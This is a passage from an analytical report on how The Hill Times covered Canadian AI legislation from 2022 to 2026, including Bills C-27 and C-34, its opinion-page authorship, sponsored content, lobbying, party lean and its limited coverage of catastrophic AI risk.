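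Bill C-34 went to the House heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting the week of November 16. MediaPolicy.ca reported that, as of December 5, one day of testimony remained and amendments would follow in the new year. The Liberals have a majority, so Miller can decide which amendments pass.

Three searches found no Hill Times articles on Bill C-34, but they could easily have missed some. It would be surprising if a newspaper that covers Parliament had ignored a bill the House debated for three days. The searches did find coverage in The Wire Report. Collins (2026), in *MPs eager to move forward on C-34*, reported that opposition MPs wanted more transparency about the new regulator. The Conservative MP Rachael Thomas saw "big questions" about its powers. The Wire Report also published interviews about the bill in August and September.

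General news outlets also covered this bill. Griffin (2026), in *‘Waiting too long’*, reported in October that young people were among those asking for a stronger bill. Parents and teenagers have a direct stake in an age limit, so coverage of this bill depended less on a specialist paper than coverage of AIDA did.

### Transparency and frontier AI

In late July, Solomon opened a public consultation on AI transparency, which was to run until September 23. The consultation covered how people should be able to identify AI-generated content and tell when they are dealing with an AI system, according to The Canadian Press' *Human or AI bot?* (2026). It also covered public information about what systems can and can't do, tracking serious incidents, and ways to identify the activity of AI agents. Champagne's 2023 amendments to AIDA would have made the first three legal duties for some companies.

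Parliament also discussed frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. In February, Thériault asked Solomon what he would do about superintelligence, and Solomon answered that the government should be neither "cheerleaders or doomsayers". In April, Senator Claude Carignan asked whether Canada would get access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Solomon had met Anthropic's leaders that morning but would not give details. In September, he told reporters that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*).

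We found no Hill Times articles from autumn 2026 on the transparency consultation or frontier AI safety. The later of the two copies of its AI page dates from March, so neither could list any.

The table gives the latest confirmed status of each plan. Any status dated spring or earlier may have changed by December. A dash does not mean the paper ignored the subject.

| Plan | Minister | Latest confirmed position | Known Hill Times news |
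|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data bill | Solomon | Not yet introduced (April 14, 2026) | Benson, Glass, Legree |
| National AI strategy | Solomon | Not yet published (April 14, 2026) | – |
| Transparency consultation | Solomon | Due to close September 23, 2026 | – |
| Bill C-34, online harms and chatbots | Miller | Heritage committee, amendments to come (December 5, 2026) | – |
| Bill C-16, sexual deepfakes | Fraser | Before Parliament (April 14, 2026) | – |
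| Bill C-8, cybersecurity | Gary Anandasangaree | Before Parliament (February 5, 2026) | – |

### From one bill to many

In 2023 a reporter could follow AI law by watching one committee. By the end of 2026, Solomon or other witnesses had discussed AI or Bill C-34 at the industry, ethics, heritage, and science and research committees, as well as in the Senate. Four reporters wrote the five known stories. Each story appears to cover one part of the subject, such as a database or a promised bill. No public headline or caption suggests that anyone at the paper connected these parts, though a subscriber may know of a story that did.

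The change also left reporters with less to check. Bill C-27 had a text, a list of meetings and a minister who had to give a committee his amendments. Most of the later stories concerned legislation that nobody outside the government had seen, so reporters could do little more than record a minister's promise and follow up on it later. Legree's report did some of this follow-up by giving a narrower description of the plan that Benson had covered in September.

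Some of the coverage may have moved to The Wire Report, which sells its own subscriptions. Legree's story appeared in both titles, but a Hill Times reader can't count on such overlap. Even a reader with access to both could miss the connection to AI, because The Wire Report filed Collins's article on Bill C-34 under online harms, politics and social media.

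## Whose views the paper carries, and whether it leans

Outside contributors write most of what The Hill Times files under "Artificial intelligence". The paper's AI page shows a limited number of items at a time, so this count combines six copies of the page saved between December 2024 and March 2026. Together they list 57 different items, of which 44 (77%) are opinion pieces, 11 are news stories and two are features.

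This count leaves out eight photo captions that have no byline. Five plainly belong to guest columns, such as the one by Stockdale, Swartz and Koppang Telford (2025) on AI adoption and training. The other three could be news or opinion. Including all eight would put the opinion share between 75% and 80%.

A bigger weakness is that the sample runs only from May 2024 to February 2026, so it misses the first two years of Bill C-27, including all the committee hearings. It also has gaps within that period, and the paper's tagging is loose enough to include a column about soil health. There is no matching count for other subjects either. Guest columns are cheap to publish, and the paper may well run three or four for every news story on housing or defence too.

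The 11 news stories suit a readership of public servants. Six are about the government's own use of AI, which AIDA would not have covered. Marlo Glass wrote four of the six. Counting two of her stories, one on storing government data with American companies and one on whether public servants would lose their jobs to AI, there are seven known federal AI stories between September 2025 and March 2026.

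### Who writes the opinion pieces

The AI page gives authors' names but not their employers. The table groups authors by the positions they are publicly known for and leaves doubtful cases unclassified, so it is only a rough guide.

| Author's main post | Opinion pieces |
|---|---|
| University | 9 |
| Company or business association | 9 |
| Other non-profit or public body | 6 |
| Regular Hill Times columnist | 3 |
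| Advocacy group | 1 |
| Not placed | 16 |

Because 16 pieces are unplaced, these counts don't show whether business or academia has more space. Advocacy groups wrote few of the pieces, even though civil liberties groups were prominent in the paper's news stories about Bill C-27. They seem to reach Hill Times readers mainly by talking to reporters, while companies and professors write their own articles.

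Many guest authors ask the government to support their own field. Lisa Lambert, who heads the quantum industry's association, and Michele Mosca wrote that the AI Strategy Task Force must treat quantum computing as central. Viviane Poupon of the Brain Canada Foundation called brain research an untapped asset in the AI race. They may be right, but their columns are more useful to officials for learning who wants funding than for judging which request is strongest.

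### The argument over AIDA

Only two of the 44 opinion captions mention AIDA or Bill C-27, which is unsurprising given when the sample starts. Older pages add at least two more columns. The writers' organisations have republished two of these four columns in full. Only a headline or caption is public for the others.

The earliest, from November 2022, had the headline "The AI and Data Act needs a reset". Yuan Stevens, the McGill University researcher Jesse Cnockaert had quoted that spring, made a similar demand on May 13, 2024. Her caption in The Hill Times said Champagne needed to "start fresh" because the act fell short.

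Two weeks later the paper published *A North American approach to artificial intelligence requires a shift in Canada* (Burke, 2024), a criticism of the bill by the chief executive of the Canadian American Business Council. Burke complained that the bill had moved too slowly and that its rules were too broad. In her view, it treated low-risk and high-risk systems similarly and made demands of companies that no other country did. She preferred the approach of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia, which she said had left the job to existing regulators. Canada could then follow the technical standards emerging among its allies, she argued, and companies could sell the same product on both sides of the border.

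Burke's point about trade is reasonable, but her account of the bill is weak. AIDA's main duties applied to "high-impact" systems, and Champagne's amendments had narrowed that term to seven classes six months before she wrote. She also left the European Union off her list of comparable countries, though the amendments were meant to match its law. Jean-François Gagné, an AI adviser, had already given MPs a better version of her complaint. He said the seven classes covered too many applications, and a health care start-up could face high costs before it had a product (from openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #101 for Industry, Science and Technology*).

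The one column known to have supported the bill, *AI regulation in Canada is moving forward*, appeared in May 2023, a month after second reading. In it, Hadfield, Arai and Gazendam defended the feature critics most disliked, that AIDA left so much to regulations. They argued that AI changes quickly and that expert agencies can rewrite a regulation faster than MPs can amend a law, so the law should be general and the details should come later.

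Hadfield and colleagues did see a problem with the timetable, because the government expected to spend two years on the regulations and companies would not know what was allowed in the meantime. They proposed a "safe harbour", a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain standards. For example, a lender could use an AI model to approve loans without fear of penalties if a certified auditor had examined the model and declared it fair. They argued that this would give companies more certainty than delaying legislation, as many people wanted to do.

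The proposal depends heavily on the auditors. If they were lenient, or if their tests missed a kind of discrimination, a rejected borrower would face a lender the law had already excused. The column also described regulation as a "less political process" and treated that as an advantage. Jim Balsillie, who called the bill democratically illegitimate, would presumably have called it the main defect. The main disagreement was over how far to trust the industry department to work out the details, and there was little such trust after the dispute over Champagne's unpublished amendments.

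### Policy Briefings and sponsored content

The company announces the subjects of its Policy Briefings a year at a time so that advertisers can plan. The Hill Times' *Media Kit 2023* (2023) lists a briefing on digital privacy and security for May 3 and briefings on innovation for February 1 and October 16. Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 calendar has a briefing on AI, so articles about it had to fit under a heading such as innovation, privacy or telecoms.

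An association that wants officials' attention can offer a guest column for a Hill Times supplement, buy an advertisement in the same supplement, or do both. In its 2025 advertising kit, The Hill Times recommends sponsored content as "the perfect complement" to a government relations package. The buyer gets five mailings in an afternoon newsletter and a story page on the website, with a headline, a photo and its logo beside the words "Sponsored by". A print advertisement that looks like an article must have the word "ADVERTISEMENT" at the top.

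The innovation briefing planned for October 20, 2025, which had an October 14 deadline for advertisers, shows how this works and how hard it is to trace. On October 20 the paper published two guest columns filed under AI. Michelle McLean argued that no sector offered a better return on AI than health care. Moore (2025), in *AI presents potential, and aspects that should give us pause*, argued that new technologies need help from the social sciences and humanities because people have to understand those technologies in terms of social and ethical norms. Both columns would fit an innovation briefing, and Moore's page invites readers to sign up for the Policy Briefings newsletter.

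The matching date is weak evidence, though. The 2025 kit schedules 29 briefings, so more than a quarter of the year's editions should have one. Seven of the 28 known guest columns on AI from that year (25%) ran on a briefing date, about what chance would produce. Most guest columns on AI probably reach the paper in the ordinary way.

The advertisers are even harder to identify. In December 2025, seven weeks after Moore wrote her piece, its page displayed sponsored articles about digital networks, biologic medicines and an industrial opportunity that Canada was supposedly missing. In March 2026, a sponsored article about what 2026 would demand of cybersecurity leaders appeared beside Burke's column from May 2024. The website evidently puts current sponsored content next to old articles, so a reader can't infer from the layout that a sponsor had anything to do with a column. The column by Stockdale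 and colleagues appeared beside a dairy promotion and a sponsored open letter about Bill C-2, a border security bill, so some advertisers do want to influence particular legislation.

The company says that it is independently owned and that its website offers "objective analysis". No documented case has turned up of an advertiser changing a story about AI. The best evidence in the paper's favour is Stuart Benson's February 2024 report that more than two-thirds of the government's meetings on Bill C-27 were with businesses, which a newspaper anxious to please corporate advertisers would have had little reason to print.

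Advertising could still affect which subjects get a supplement. The sales department's calendar and the editors' calendar are nearly identical, and choosing a subject with few likely advertisers would cost the paper revenue. A stronger test would be to go through a year of printed briefings and check whether the organisations that bought space also had guest columns. Several university libraries could provide the back issues.

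### Lobbying

The Hill Times has a lobbying section, and its publisher also produces The Lobby Monitor for people who follow lobbying closely. None of the 57 items on the paper's AI page has a caption about lobbying, but the paper may file stories about AI lobbying in the lobbying section instead, where readers who rely on the AI page would miss them.

The Hill Times publishes a list of the Top 100 Lobbyists every year. The 2023 list was due on March 20 and the 2025 list in early March, with an advertising deadline six days before. The lobbyists it ranks read the paper, and their clients advertise in it. There is no sign that anyone can pay for a place, but a lobbyist on the list has a reason to think well of the paper, and a firm with several names on it has a reason to advertise in that issue.

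A reader who wants harder evidence can use the federal lobbying registry. When a lobbyist arranges a conversation with a minister, an MP or a senior official, the lobbyist or the lobbyist's employer must file a communication report by the 15th of the following month. The report lists the date, the official's name and the general subject, but not what anyone asked for. Emails and letters do not require a report.

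These rules limit how well the registry could be used to check Benson's story. His figures came from Andrew Clement's count of the meetings on the industry department's own list. Lobbyists generally don't have to report a policy discussion that the official initiated, and a meeting with junior staff doesn't count either. Many of the business meetings could therefore be missing from the registry even if the department's list was accurate. The registry would be more useful for finding meetings that the department left out, and that Clement therefore didn't count, since any company that asked to see the minister about AIDA should appear there.

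### A columnist before the committee

Erica Ifill, a regular columnist for the paper, testified on the bill before the Industry committee on December 5, 2023. She appeared as a journalist and podcast founder, speaking for herself and not for the newspaper. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, she wanted AIDA to be "its own bill" so that MPs could examine it more closely.

Ifill was mainly concerned with people AI systems get wrong. She said that the technology tends to misidentify racialised and non-binary people and that self-driving cars had trouble recognising women. She also described someone whose loan application fails because of race, gender, religion or where they live. She argued that such errors do more damage at scale, and most of all when government agencies make them.

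That led to her strongest objection, that AIDA would exempt much of government, including national security and law enforcement. She expected immigration to be another area of heavy AI use. She was right about the exemption, since the bill covered only the private sector. Splitting the bill would not have solved her problem, because a separate AIDA with the same scope would still have left out the police.

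She also criticised her own profession, telling MPs that Canada should have had a "more robust journalistic tech field" to explain AI to the public. The criticism applies fairly well to The Hill Times, whose reporters described the politics of AIDA better than its contents.

MPs heard from other contributors to the paper's opinion pages besides Ifill. Clement testified on the bill, and another witness recalled Gillian Hadfield doing so (in a transcript on openparliament.ca). An MP who read a column and then heard similar testimony may therefore have been hearing from the same person twice.

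### Party politics

The paper shows no clear party lean on AI. The most prominent critic of Bill C-27 in its coverage was Brian Masse, a New Democrat, but reporters also sought and printed the Liberal government's replies. Columnists have both praised and attacked Evan Solomon. Gideon Christian called his appointment "a bold move", while Bhagwant Sandhu, a regular columnist, warned of "legislative neglect" if Ottawa did not take on its role as a regulator.

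The regular columnists come from more than one party. The 22 listed beside Burke's column include Sheila Copps, a former Liberal deputy prime minister, and Tim Powers, a Conservative strategist. An editorial promoted beside Moore's column in December 2025 agreed with the Bloc Québécois leader that the Liberals did not consult enough.

The Liberals governed for the whole period, so it is hard to tell whether The Hill Times leans against them or is critical of every government. Either kind of paper would have published much the same stories about AIDA. The three openly available stories on the bill also include few Conservative voices, although Conservatives moved most of the amendments that the committee considered. Benson's autumn 2023 story built its political criticism around Masse, perhaps only because Masse was available to comment.

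### Industry and civil society

The Hill Times leans in its coverage of AI legislation, and the lean differs between its news and opinion pages. The three open stories about Bill C-27 gave most of their space to civil liberties groups, academics and other critics who thought the bill protected people too little, and less to business. An executive who read only those stories would not have learned that many companies also disliked the bill, or why.

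The opinion pages partly offset this. At least nine of the 44 pieces came from companies or business associations, and many others were about using AI in hospitals, factories or government offices. Ulrike Bahr-Gedalia of the Chamber of Commerce argued that clear privacy rules would help businesses adopt AI. Anyone can also buy sponsored content, which in practice favours large organisations, including some that aren't companies. A sponsored article about Canadian wildlife appeared beside Burke's column.

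Three news stories are too few to show a policy. Reporters also tend to call people who are complaining, and in 2023 and 2024 civil liberties groups were complaining loudly and were easy to reach. Later coverage looks less one-sided, judging by the caption on Glass's September 2025 story about data storage. The caption cited a survey of public servants by the consulting firm KPMG and Solomon's view that Canada sometimes needs American technology companies.

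### Catastrophic risk

The paper has given little visible attention to the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. None of the 57 captions on the AI page mentions extinction, loss of human control or AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction. The closest is the caption for a column by Gwynne Dyer, who wrote that the biggest AI companies were borrowing heavily to build something "they don't even fully understand". Judging by the caption, he was mainly worried about the money. In Benson's February 2024 story, Balsillie mentioned existential harms only to accuse the industry of using them as a distraction.

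This silence did not extend to Parliament. At the hearing where Ifill testified, Jérémie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, told MPs that nobody could predict what the next generation of AI systems could do. According to openparliament.ca, he wanted Canada to forbid some advanced systems until developers had a scientific way to make that prediction. He also recommended adopting an American rule that had required companies training very large models to report whether the models could copy themselves or help design biological weapons. Ryan Turnbull, Champagne's parliamentary secretary, said that listening to Harris felt like being in a horror movie.

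In January 2026 the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics gave the first hour of a meeting to a single witness, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs AI Governance and Safety Canada. Two committees had now heard about extreme risks, two years apart, so The Hill Times, which covers Parliament, could have covered the subject by reporting on their hearings.

None of the 57 items has a caption about the debate over frontier AI, which is hard to explain as an accident of sampling. Still, captions are a poor guide to what a long article contains, and the latest copy of the AI page dates from March 2026, before the debate grew much louder that autumn. The paper's contributors mostly write about how Canada can use AI and who should pay for it, and its reporters mostly write about how the government uses AI and when it will legislate. A reader could follow this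 coverage closely and have little idea why some researchers think AI could be dangerous on a much larger scale.
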